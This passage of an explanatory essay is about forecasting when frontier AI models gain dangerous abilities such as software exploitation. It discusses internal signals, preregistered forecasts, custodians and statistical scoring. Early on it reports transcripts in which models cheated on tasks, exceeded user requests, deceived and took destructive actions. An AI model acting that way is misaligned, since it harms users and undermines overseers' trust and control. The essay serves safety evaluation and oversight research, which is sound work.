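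A model can recognize that a text is about hacking without being able to hack anything, so a feature for the topic may appear long before the model learns to exploit software flaws. When the "security bypass" feature was active in Mythos Preview, it showed what kind of thing the model was doing but gave little information about how good the model was at it. To forecast the skill, a developer would need a signal for some part of the mechanism behind it, like the previous-token head in Howe's experiments.

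Monitoring that starts with post-training can also start too late, because an alarm on reinforcement learning transcripts misses the start of any behavior that was present before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic took transcripts in which the finished Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the finished model and the original pretrained model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked more often. But the pretrained model already showed many of the bad behaviors, and it was slightly more prone to deception and destructive actions. The comparison is imperfect because text written by the finished model may have nudged the pretrained one toward misbehaving.

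### Forecasts from smaller runs

Developers have had much more success in forecasting loss and benchmark scores. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their final losses and extended it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation OpenAI used. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss.

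OpenAI also forecast a capability of GPT-4, writing short programs that pass a set of tests. It used HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, and models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It extrapolated the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, which falls roughly as αC^(−k), where C is training computation and α and k are positive constants.

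As a made-up example, suppose this average is 2.0 for one small model and 1.4 for another with ten times the computation. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the average by 0.7, so a model with a thousand times more computation than the second should reach about 0.48. These three averages correspond to typical pass rates of 14%, 25% and 62%.

The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, but it published them together with the results, so outsiders can't verify that the predictions came first. Even so, OpenAI predicted a number that could have turned out wrong, which makes this much closer to a prospective test than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has reported for the internal signals above.

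The method can't predict performance on problems that every smaller model always fails, because there is no trend to extend. These are the problems where an internal signal would help most. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and could make good predictions only where several smaller models sometimes succeeded. Trends can also reverse, as they did on one task where models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 did well on it, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong answer.

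*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta later refined this approach for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on a science benchmark, then converted this into accuracy using results from older models. The forecast extended over a ten-thousandfold range of computation and only slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

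*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 100,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate over the first half of the run, and the curve closely matched the second half. This method is a demanding baseline for any internal signal in post-training, because it needs only scores that developers already collect. Like the HumanEval method, it doesn't help predict an ability whose score is still zero.

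In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic compares each new model's capabilities with a trend from earlier models. It reports that Mythos 5 was on the trend line but Mythos Preview was above it. A forecast from the trend would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. That ability was the main reason Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

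A forecast also needs a stated threshold, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's capability tests often lack one. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the new model had not reached the company's next level of biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what result would have changed that decision, and doubts that such tests will detect a sudden advance before it happens.

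Anthropic has reported some warning signs during frontier training runs. It says the second half of Sonnet 5's run looked unhealthy, which may partly explain the model's weaker results on factual questions. For Mythos Preview, it says "early indications" in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Because of them, it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, which it had never done before. It does not describe the indications, which could have been benchmark scores from early snapshots, the loss, an internal signal or some combination. It also does not date them or report any prediction made from them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much warning they gave.

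## What must be fixed before a frontier run starts

Outsiders can check a forecast only if it is written down before training begins. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers describe models in great detail after training but rarely state beforehand what they expect a model to do, with the final loss as the main exception. Developers could borrow a lot from seismologists and medical researchers, who have dealt with this problem for longer.

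### What the document contains

Here is what a registration might look like for a made-up run of 10 trillion tokens, where the developer wants a warning before the model can find exploitable flaws in software:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding a memory error in an unfamiliar C program and writing an input that triggers it |
| Behavioral test | 300 unpublished programs, ten attempts at each; the score is the share of attempts that succeed |
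| Elicitation | The same short fine-tune, tools and token limit at every checkpoint |
| Event | A score of at least 20% at three checkpoints in a row, dated to the first |
| Internal signal | The accuracy of a probe on layer 40, computed by the enclosed code |
| Alarm | Accuracy of at least 75% at two checkpoints in a row, dated to the second |
| Prediction | The event comes at 1.1 to 1.4 times the number of tokens at the alarm |
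| Checkpoints | One every 100 billion tokens, all saved and all scored |
| Failure | An event outside the interval, an event with no earlier alarm, or an alarm with no event by the end of the interval |

The capability entry has to specify a single test. If a developer registers "hacking ability" and runs five hacking tests, the scores will probably pass 20% at five different times, and one of those times may well fall inside the predicted interval.

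Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out an ability, can decide the result. Suppose plain prompting puts the event at checkpoint 60, while a short fine-tune puts it at checkpoint 45. An alarm at checkpoint 50 is then ten checkpoints early by the first method and five late by the second. Weak elicitation makes the signal look better than it is, so a developer worried about misuse should use the strongest method it is able to run at every checkpoint. Testers also improve over a run that lasts months. If they use better prompts only on later checkpoints, the score can jump even though the model has barely changed. They should keep the registered procedure for the official score and report results from better methods separately.

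A description of the signal in words leaves too many choices open. Even for a simple correlation, a written plan without the analysis code does not fully prevent researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want (Röseler, 2025, *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*). Internal signals involve many more choices than a correlation, as the two versions of RankMe show.

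For a probe, the code must also cover the fitting. A probe from an earlier model generally won't work on a new one, because the new model stores information along different directions. The developer therefore has to register the layer, the training examples and the program that fits a fresh probe at each checkpoint, rather than a finished probe. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the file also needs a rule for choosing the matching feature in the new model, and a plan in case there isn't one, since Anthropic found no usable feature for grader awareness.

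The prediction is a ratio because Howe's fixed gap did not hold when the learning rate or batch size changed. An alarm at 4 trillion tokens would put the event between 4.4 and 5.6 trillion, an interval that contains 13 checkpoints. If the developer saved only one checkpoint per trillion tokens, the interval would contain only the one at 5 trillion. An ability first detected at that checkpoint could have emerged at any point after 4 trillion tokens, including before the interval began.

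The measured lead time starts at the alarm's second checkpoint, because nobody could have acted on the alarm sooner. It ends at the first of the event's three checkpoints, because the model already had the ability by then. Both choices shorten the measured lead time, which is better than exaggerating it.

Some outcomes are neither successes nor failures. An alarm at 8 trillion tokens gives an interval that ends at 11.2 trillion, after the run is over. If the ability has not appeared by the end of training, the forecast might still have been right. Howe separates runs like this, which could have gained the ability with more training, from runs in which it could not form. The registration should state in advance that runs ending before the interval does count as undecided, so that the developer can't call them near misses later. If there is no alarm and the ability does not appear, the signal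 has avoided a false alarm, but the run provides no evidence about lead time.

### An event that a late outlier cannot move

One tempting definition puts the event at the first checkpoint that scores at least half of the run's own maximum. It seems fair because it adjusts to easy and hard tests. Here are made-up scores from a run with ten checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
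|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 2% | 6% | 22% | 33% | 39% | 41% | 40% | 86% | 42% |

The 86% at checkpoint 9 is an error, perhaps from a bug in the grading program. Without it, the maximum is 42%, and the score reaches half of that at checkpoint 4, which is when the event occurs. Including the error raises the threshold from 21% to 43% and moves the event to checkpoint 9, so a correct forecast of checkpoint 4 fails and a wrong forecast of checkpoint 9 passes. The rule in the registration, which requires 20% at three checkpoints in a row, keeps the event at checkpoint 4. It would also ignore a single high score early in the run.

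The half-of-maximum rule also can't be applied until the run is over, because the maximum may still rise. It yields an event in every run that scores above zero, so the developer could never record a false alarm. For example, a model that never got past 2% would have "gained" the ability at 1%. Howe gave up this rule after it failed twice.

The rule should require the score to stay above the threshold for a fixed number of checkpoints, not until the end of training, because models can lose abilities. Howe reports that the induction score of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. A rule that required the score to stay above 0.5 until the end might classify this model as never having learned induction.

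### Who holds the file and who scores it

A developer will not want to publish its plans for a frontier model on the day training starts, but it can publish a hash of them, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the contents have not changed. The file should include a long random string, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short file by hashing every likely version of it. If OpenAI had published a hash of its forecast of GPT-4's programming score before the model finished training, outsiders could have verified that the forecast was not changed afterward.

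A hash proves only that a file existed, so a developer could publish 20 hashes for 20 different intervals and open only the file that turned out to be right. It could also leave a failed prediction sealed. An outside custodian can prevent both by holding the files, stating publicly how many there are for each run, and opening all of them on a fixed date, even if the developer cancels the run. The custodian could withhold the test programs for security reasons but should always release the thresholds, the interval and the verdict.

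The file must eventually be public because a registration helps only if people compare it with the results. *Its Ariely time* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a psychology article whose abstract called the study preregistered, although its evidence did not come from the registered plan. The article never mentioned this, but readers could see the mismatch because the plan was public.

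Earthquake researchers already have a custodian of this kind, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the California competition it grew out of, in which scientists had to forecast the earthquakes of 2006 to 2011 using only data from before 2006. CSEP took over and extended these tests. In their review of CSEP's first decade, Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) say that modelers must specify a forecast with "zero degrees of freedom". Everyone agrees in advance on the region, the scoring and the source of the earthquake data, and neither modelers nor testers may reinterpret those data afterwards. For forecasts that change over time, the testing center installs the model from registered source code and runs it itself. By 2018, CSEP had four centers testing more than 400 models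 and model versions.

Custody can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (2026) compares over 50,000 next-day forecasts with 597 earthquakes. The forecasts came from 27 models that CSEP ran automatically between 2007 and 2018. In the supplement, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report that processing failures permanently destroyed some forecasts and that CSEP had to retire one model over a software license. A custodian for AI forecasts should therefore run the sealed code early, on checkpoints from an older model, to check that it still works.

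Inside the company, one team should compute the signal and another should score behavior, with neither seeing the other's results. Testers who knew the alarm had just gone off might try harder on the next checkpoint, or recheck the low scores but not the high ones. The signal team has less room for judgment because its code is fixed, but it may still have to decide how to handle a damaged checkpoint. A third person or the custodian can combine the two records once both are complete.

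### Live forecasts and stored samples

A developer could copy CSEP and compute the signal as each checkpoint arrives. It could also reload saved checkpoints and compute the signal later, whereas seismologists can't take a new measurement of the ground as it was last year. Medical researchers who store blood or tissue are in a similar position to the developer, and they have a study design for this situation.

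The 2008 PRoBE design combines prospective specimen collection with retrospective blinded evaluation. Suppose researchers want to know whether a protein in the blood predicts cancer. They enroll people like those who would eventually take the test, then collect and freeze their blood before anyone knows who will become ill. Once the outcomes are known, they randomly select some people who developed cancer and some who did not. Laboratory staff measure the protein without knowing which group each sample came from. Before this evaluation starts, the researchers must define the test completely and set the lowest performance they would accept.

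*A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* shows how strict blinding can be. The people who prepared the samples and ran the measurements had no access to patients' clinical information until all measurements were complete. The researchers also set aside 30% of the data to validate the combination of markers they found.

In a training run, the checkpoints correspond to the frozen blood, the emergence event to the diagnosis, and the internal signal to the protein. The developer saves checkpoints on the registered schedule, one team dates the event, and a second team then runs the sealed code without having seen the scores. This is still a prospective test, because the rule existed before the outcome. Earthquake researchers have a similar method. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls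 it delayed prospective testing and says it isolates models from any data that came after the forecast date.

The developer needs to be stricter than PRoBE in one way, by sealing the rule before training starts. PRoBE requires researchers to define the test completely before the laboratory work, but not before they collect the blood. This is reasonable with thousands of patients, since a researcher who knows how many became ill still can't tell which frozen sample should test positive. But a single training run has only one event date for each capability, and many employees will know it. Anyone who wrote the rule after the run could choose an interval to fit that date.

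Older runs can still be useful. Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009), in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*, set four conditions for testing a new marker on samples from a past clinical trial:

1. There must be enough samples, and they must represent the patients in the trial.
2. The test must work reliably on stored material.
3. Before any laboratory work, the researchers must write a complete plan for evaluating one fully defined test.
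4. They must confirm the result with samples from at least one similar but separate study.

The second condition is easy to overlook when saving checkpoints. Some signals depend on the updates that training would make next, so computing them may require the state of the training algorithm and the exact batch of data. A developer that saves only the weights can't recover that state or batch later.

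Simon and colleagues also rank the evidence. A study of archived samples reaches their top level only when at least one other study has given a consistent result, while a trial designed to test the marker can reach it alone. They warn that testing many markers on samples from the same trial makes false positives more likely. Several teams testing different signals on the same set of checkpoints would have the same problem.

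By this standard, a backtest on archived frontier runs would be respectable evidence, but its best use is to eliminate bad signals before registration. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) used past earthquakes to screen forecasting models in the same way. A good score might show only that a model fitted the data used to build it. Repeated failure was more informative because it suggested that the model could not fit even the data already available, although poor data or a software error could also have caused it.

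### When the alarm changes the outcome

Unlike an earthquake forecaster, a developer that acts on an alarm may prevent the event the alarm was meant to predict, as Anthropic may have done when it fixed training problems. Doctors face a similar problem because a worrying test result may change how they treat a patient or how hard they look for the disease. PRoBE avoids this because researchers measure the marker only after the outcomes are known.

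A developer gets the same protection if it waits until after the run to compute the signal, but then it receives no warning. This is acceptable for a first test, because the developer has little reason to trust an unproven signal and can continue its ordinary safety evaluations. If it intervened on its first warning, it might never learn whether the warning was correct. Biderman and colleagues likewise treat predicting the outcome of training as an earlier and easier stage than intervening in it.

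Once a signal has passed such a test, or if the capability is too dangerous to wait for one, the developer can compute the signal during the run and register how it will respond to the results. It can respond without changing the weights by strengthening security, further limiting staff access or running extra evaluations. The extra evaluations should not count toward the event, because the added effort could make its date earlier.

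If the developer changes the training, it can also continue training an unaltered copy from the checkpoint where the alarm went off. In the made-up run, the copy would need up to 1.6 trillion more tokens after an alarm at 4 trillion. The developer would be deliberately training a model that might gain a dangerous ability, so the copy would have to stay isolated. Without a copy, the record should list the forecast as interrupted rather than as a success or a false alarm.

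### Changes to the training recipe

Developers usually depart from the plan during a run of several months, for example by changing the data mix, adjusting the learning rate, or returning to an earlier checkpoint after the loss suddenly rises. These changes can affect when the event occurs, even if nobody has reacted to an alarm.

The file should include every change the developer already plans. If a large amount of security code will be added to the training data at 6 trillion tokens, the model will probably get better at finding security flaws soon afterwards. Staff who know this could forecast the improvement without looking inside the model, so whoever sets the baseline needs the same schedule.

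The developer can set limits on unplanned changes in advance. The registration might declare the forecast void if, before the interval ends, the learning rate departs from its planned value by more than 20% or new material replaces more than 5% of the remaining data. These limits are only examples, and a developer would have to choose its own from smaller runs. Someone who has seen neither the signal nor the scores should decide whether a change is over the limit, and the custodian should publish void forecasts along with the rest. Otherwise, a developer could use some change as an excuse to discard a forecast that was going badly.

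When training returns to an earlier checkpoint, the token count should be reset to its value at that checkpoint. Any alarm from the abandoned stretch should stay in the record, because it would have gone off in practice.

After a large change, the old threshold and interval may no longer apply. Howe recommends measuring them again whenever a new recipe could alter how long an ability takes to form. The developer can then seal a new file for the rest of the run, as long as neither the alarm nor the event has occurred.

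### Evidence that registration changes results

The best-known evidence comes from psychology, where some journals publish registered reports. The journal reviews the plan for such a report and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

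Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points. But the gap is large, and Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce both the selective publication of successes and false positives. Published studies of internal signals that weren't registered could have the same bias.

Registration without details seems to do much less. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 statistical tests and found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Many registrations were too vague to restrict what researchers did with their data. Where a registration came with an analysis plan, there was evidence of less of both. A developer that only announced it was "testing an early-warning signal"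 would therefore gain little credibility. It would need the full document and a commitment to publish the verdict, which serves the same purpose as the journal's early acceptance.

### Room for exploration

Registration fixes only the official forecast, which addresses the common objection that it stifles exploration. Exploration is still needed, because nobody should expect the first signal a developer registers to be the best one. Researchers can examine every checkpoint for other patterns, provided they say that they found those patterns afterwards. Howe's ratio rule began this way. Developers can also register more than one signal, if they count all of them.

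The objection is stronger when it concerns timing, because someone could find a better signal halfway through a frontier run and might have to wait months to test it on the next model. CSEP avoided this problem by accepting new forecasting models throughout its California experiment. A developer could similarly seal an additional file during the run, on the same terms that apply after a change of recipe.

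Past forecasts can also help with exploration. *A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025) publishes CSEP's forecasts for California, so researchers can try new scoring methods on predictions that nobody can change now.

Maziarz (2026) raises a more serious criticism in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*. He accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but argues that even an ideal version would not change the incentives in science or make results less fragile. A developer could follow every rule above and register only forecasts it was almost certain to get right, such as when a new model will gain an ability that every recent model has gained at about the same point. The custodian can't prevent that, but comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline would expose it.

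Fair testing doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call CSEP "a kind of gold standard" but admit that it has not come close to achieving everything people hoped for. The models that do best mostly predict aftershocks and are of little help with the largest earthquakes, which matter most. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest scoring the largest earthquakes separately, so that good results on the many small ones can't hide failures on the few that matter most. A developer that registers forecasts for many abilities should likewise score the forecasts for dangerous abilities separately.

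## Scoring forecasts when there is only one run

A frontier developer normally trains a model of a given size with a given recipe only once, so even a perfectly registered forecast produces a single hit or miss. Repeated runs are uncommon at much smaller sizes too. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion parameters each, but uses only one run of each because retraining takes so much computation.

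A single run is hard to interpret because its outcome depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that an ability can seem to improve smoothly with model size under one random seed and to jump under another, because at some sizes only certain seeds succeed. An alarm that counts as false in one run might therefore have been right in another that differed only in its seed.

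### What one hit is worth

Suppose a run lasts 20 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint every 100 billion, and the alarm comes at 6 trillion. Under Howe's ratio rule, the event should come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's token count, or between 6.66 and 8.16 trillion tokens. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because Howe measured the ratio in two-layer models and nobody knows whether it holds in a frontier model.

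If the ability were equally likely to arrive at any point in the remaining 14 trillion tokens, an interval this wide would contain the event about 11% of the time (1.5 ÷ 14). Suppose a working rule has 90% coverage, meaning that its intervals contain the event nine times out of ten. A hit would then favor the rule over a uniform guess by about 8 to 1 (90% ÷ 11%), and a miss would favor the guess by about 9 to 1 (89% ÷ 10%).

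Odds of 8 to 1 don't make the rule trustworthy. Someone who gave it a 5% chance of working before the run should give it about 31% after a hit. A hit also proves less when the alarm comes late, because the interval is wider and less of the run remains:

| Alarm (trillion tokens) | Predicted interval | Chance that a guess succeeds | What a hit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22–2.72 | 3% | 32 to 1 |
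| 6 | 6.66–8.16 | 11% | 8 to 1 |
| 12 | 13.32–16.32 | 38% | 2.4 to 1 |

The 8 to 1 ratio also depends on how the guess is defined. One could instead assume that the ability is as likely to arrive between 6 and 9 trillion tokens as between 9 and 13.5 trillion, since each is a 50% increase. The guess then succeeds 17% of the time, and a hit favors the rule by only about 5 to 1. Researchers should specify the guess when they register the forecast.

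The 90% coverage is also an assumption. All five events in Howe's test of the ratio fell inside the interval, but that only rules out coverage below 55% at 95% confidence. Showing that coverage is at least 90%, at the same confidence, would take 29 events in a row inside the interval.

A developer can learn more from one event by registering a probability for every checkpoint. The interval in the example contains 15 checkpoints. Suppose the rule gives 10% to each of the middle five and 4% to each of the other ten. An event at one of the middle five then favors the rule by 14 to 1, and an event at one of the other ten favors it by about 6 to 1.

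### Registering many abilities

Suppose the rule correctly predicts three abilities in the example run, the alarms come at about the same point, and the results are independent. The odds then multiply to about 590 to 1, and the person who started at 5% should now be about 97% confident.

Abilities in the same run are rarely independent, though. Three abilities might all depend on one component, so that their alarms and events come together. A lucky guess about one is then right about all three, so three hits give the same odds as one, 8 to 1. Even a 50% chance of such a link reduces the odds from 590 to 1 to about 15 to 1, because guessing now gets all three right about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

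A developer can look for such links beforehand by checking whether the abilities appear together across small runs with different seeds. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, use another check: they train an intermediate checkpoint for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data from a single task, and measure how scores on the other tasks change. When they trained on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science quiz, accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 percentage points. This check finds tasks that help each other, but it could miss two abilities that merely appear at the same time.

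Registering many abilities also helps show how a rule fails. With 20 alarms at around 6 trillion tokens, guessing should produce about two hits and a working rule about 18. Ten hits would suggest that the signal carries information about timing but that the interval is too narrow or in the wrong place.

### Pooling developers and calibrating on small runs

Runs at different companies differ in their data and architecture, so they provide more independent evidence than several abilities measured in one run. Post-training runs that start from the same base model provide less of it. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found that separate reinforcement learning runs tend to improve on the same problems, so ten such runs provide less evidence than ten independent tests would.

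One source can dominate a pooled record. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in a sample of public evidence on AI progress came from one measurement program at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. By a standard measure of concentration, the sample was equivalent to one with 1.85 equally represented sources. Similarly, if one developer registers 40 forecasts and two others register five each, a simple average over the forecasts mostly describes the first developer's run. It is better to score each run separately and then average those scores.

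Pooling also requires every developer to use the same version of the same test. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's main test, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so no single conversion factor would make the two sets of scores match. Similarly, an event defined by a score of 20% on a hacking test could represent different levels of skill on different versions of the test.

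Small runs can provide the data for a frontier forecast. Howe's method needs at least nine finished runs to give a 90% interval. A developer could train that many seeds at each of several model sizes and check whether the ratio between event and alarm stays the same as the models grow. If the ratio changes, the registered interval should allow for that.

The 90% may not hold for a frontier run, which is larger than any run used for calibration. Some abilities also never form in small models. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, practice on synthetic math problems produced reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Repeated runs of their 179-million-parameter model would have produced no events to calibrate on.

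### What zero false alarms proves

If an alarm's actual false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of no alarms in *n* blocked runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest false-alarm rate compatible with seeing no alarms at 95% confidence.

| Blocked runs with no alarm | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
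| 299 | 1% |

Howe's first two blind tests each had no false alarms in three blocked runs, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate above 50% on such runs. Howe also reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for the repaired alarm. The 9% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is calculated as if those runs were interchangeable, but only ten of them came from the language designed to cause false alarms. For those ten alone, the upper limit is 26%.

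Even a 9% false-alarm rate may be too high for a developer that monitors many abilities. Suppose it monitors 20, of which two arrive during the run. If the alarm detects both and has a 9% false-alarm rate on the other 18, it will give an average of 1.6 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms will be false.

### Substitutes for blocked runs at full scale

A full-scale blocked run would show whether the alarm goes off in a frontier-sized model that cannot gain the ability. Howe thinks developers could in principle do such runs at any scale, but few would train a frontier model without any code just to count false alarms. Each cheaper substitute would show only part of what a full-scale blocked run would.

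The simplest option is to block the ability in small models trained with the same recipe. This gives a clean comparison but doesn't test the larger model, which might form the same component for some other purpose, as Howe's models did in the designed language. Another option is to restart the frontier model from a checkpoint saved before the alarm and continue training without the relevant data. This model is the right size, but it has already trained on some of that data, so the ability might form anyway. An alarm in the restarted run is false only if the ability fails to appear, and a short run may end too early to tell.

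Bordt and Pawelczyk's main experiment suggests a third substitute, which is to run several experiments at once inside a single training run. They ran ten by changing 1.8% of the training data. One added texts about invented entities, and another added math problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens and reproduced the results of five earlier studies. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for a version without the experiments. They found no sign that the experiments affected each other, although their check was unsuitable for one of the ten.

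A developer could use this method to measure false alarms within the frontier run. An outside custodian might invent 40 small skills, such as using a made-up notation, and randomly choose 20 to include in the training data. The team that computes the signal would monitor all 40 without knowing which were included. If none of the 20 withheld skills set off an alarm, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 14%.

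The custodian could also vary when the model learns each included skill. Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how well their model had learned certain invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in later data. This kept learning close to a planned curve. If each skill had its own secret schedule, one run would provide many different dates to forecast from the signal. However, skills that grow steadily under such control may be easier to forecast than ones that appear suddenly.

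The resulting error rate would apply to invented skills, not to hacking or biology. Blocking a broad ability would require removing a large share of the data, and Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that changes that large may alter the model's overall behavior. They also advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviors.

Runs that fail by chance are also useful, because they use the same training data as runs that succeed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a way to produce them without training from scratch. The researchers took a finished model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and readout to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies relearned to answer in the required format and others scored near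 zero.

This method tests relearning, since most of the network keeps its earlier training. Chance failures also become harder to find as models grow. With the same mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters relearned the format every time. In ordinary training, none of the 20 Pythia models with 160 or 410 million parameters failed Baherwani and colleagues' repeated-sequence task.

### Loss curves and smoother scores

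Beating a random guess is the easiest test for an internal signal. Against a better forecast, each hit is weaker evidence. If a baseline gives the interval in the example a 60% chance, a hit favors the internal signal by only 1.5 to 1. It would then take 16 independent hits in a row to reach the 590 to 1 that three hits gave against a random guess.

The loss curve provides one such baseline. If earlier models gained an ability at about the same loss, a developer can predict when the new run will reach that loss, possibly before training starts. This requires an earlier model that gained the ability and a shared test text, because losses on different training data aren't comparable. Induction heads have an even simpler baseline, since batch size and context size alone give a good estimate of when they form.

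Behavioral scores that rise gradually can forecast performance better than the loss can. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions instead of writing their own. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five choices. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when shown the previous ones. The measures come from the model's output probabilities, so they don't require access to its activations.

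One study combined ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, and used only early checkpoints to choose among the resulting 80 scores. It used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 run to forecast accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on the amount of training.

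The new scores gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on the amount of training was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues predicted final accuracy in a finished run rather than when a jump would occur, and they did not extrapolate accuracy on harder reasoning tests. Still, forecasting from these scores is a strong baseline for an ability such as finding software flaws, where experts have already written many solutions.

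Developers can also test agents before post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) presents a behavioral test that distinguishes pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's developers first added examples resembling agents' work in the third of five training stages, so the baseline should account for that schedule.

### Fine-tuning earlier checkpoints

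The most demanding baseline comes from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They wanted to predict when models would start to succeed at a task on which all current models were still guessing. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. A developer can therefore measure this shift with different amounts of data and work backward to the point at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

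They describe a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss L falls to some point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises. Their emergence law describes how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fine-tuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data (D) and fitted all the constants together. To predict the ability without fine-tuning, they then set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. A developer that has defined its event using a short fine-tune at every checkpoint can set D to the size of that fine-tune.

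Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared its predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four benchmarks covered exam questions (MMLU), school math problems (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would still work:

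| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the last model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If these factors held within a single run, they would give much more warning than the ratio rule. For an event at 7.1 trillion tokens, they would allow a forecast between 1.7 and 3.7 trillion, while the internal alarm in the example came at 6 trillion. The conversion is rough because Snell and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and loss falls at a different rate within one run.

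An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. For LLaMA 2, an older model family from Meta, Snell and colleagues predicted that success on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, would begin 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They estimated that closing this gap would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), up from 70 billion. Checking this forecast requires a larger model trained on the same data.

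The four main tests were backtests, since the larger models already existed. As the researchers removed checkpoints from the GSM8K test, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### What has followed since

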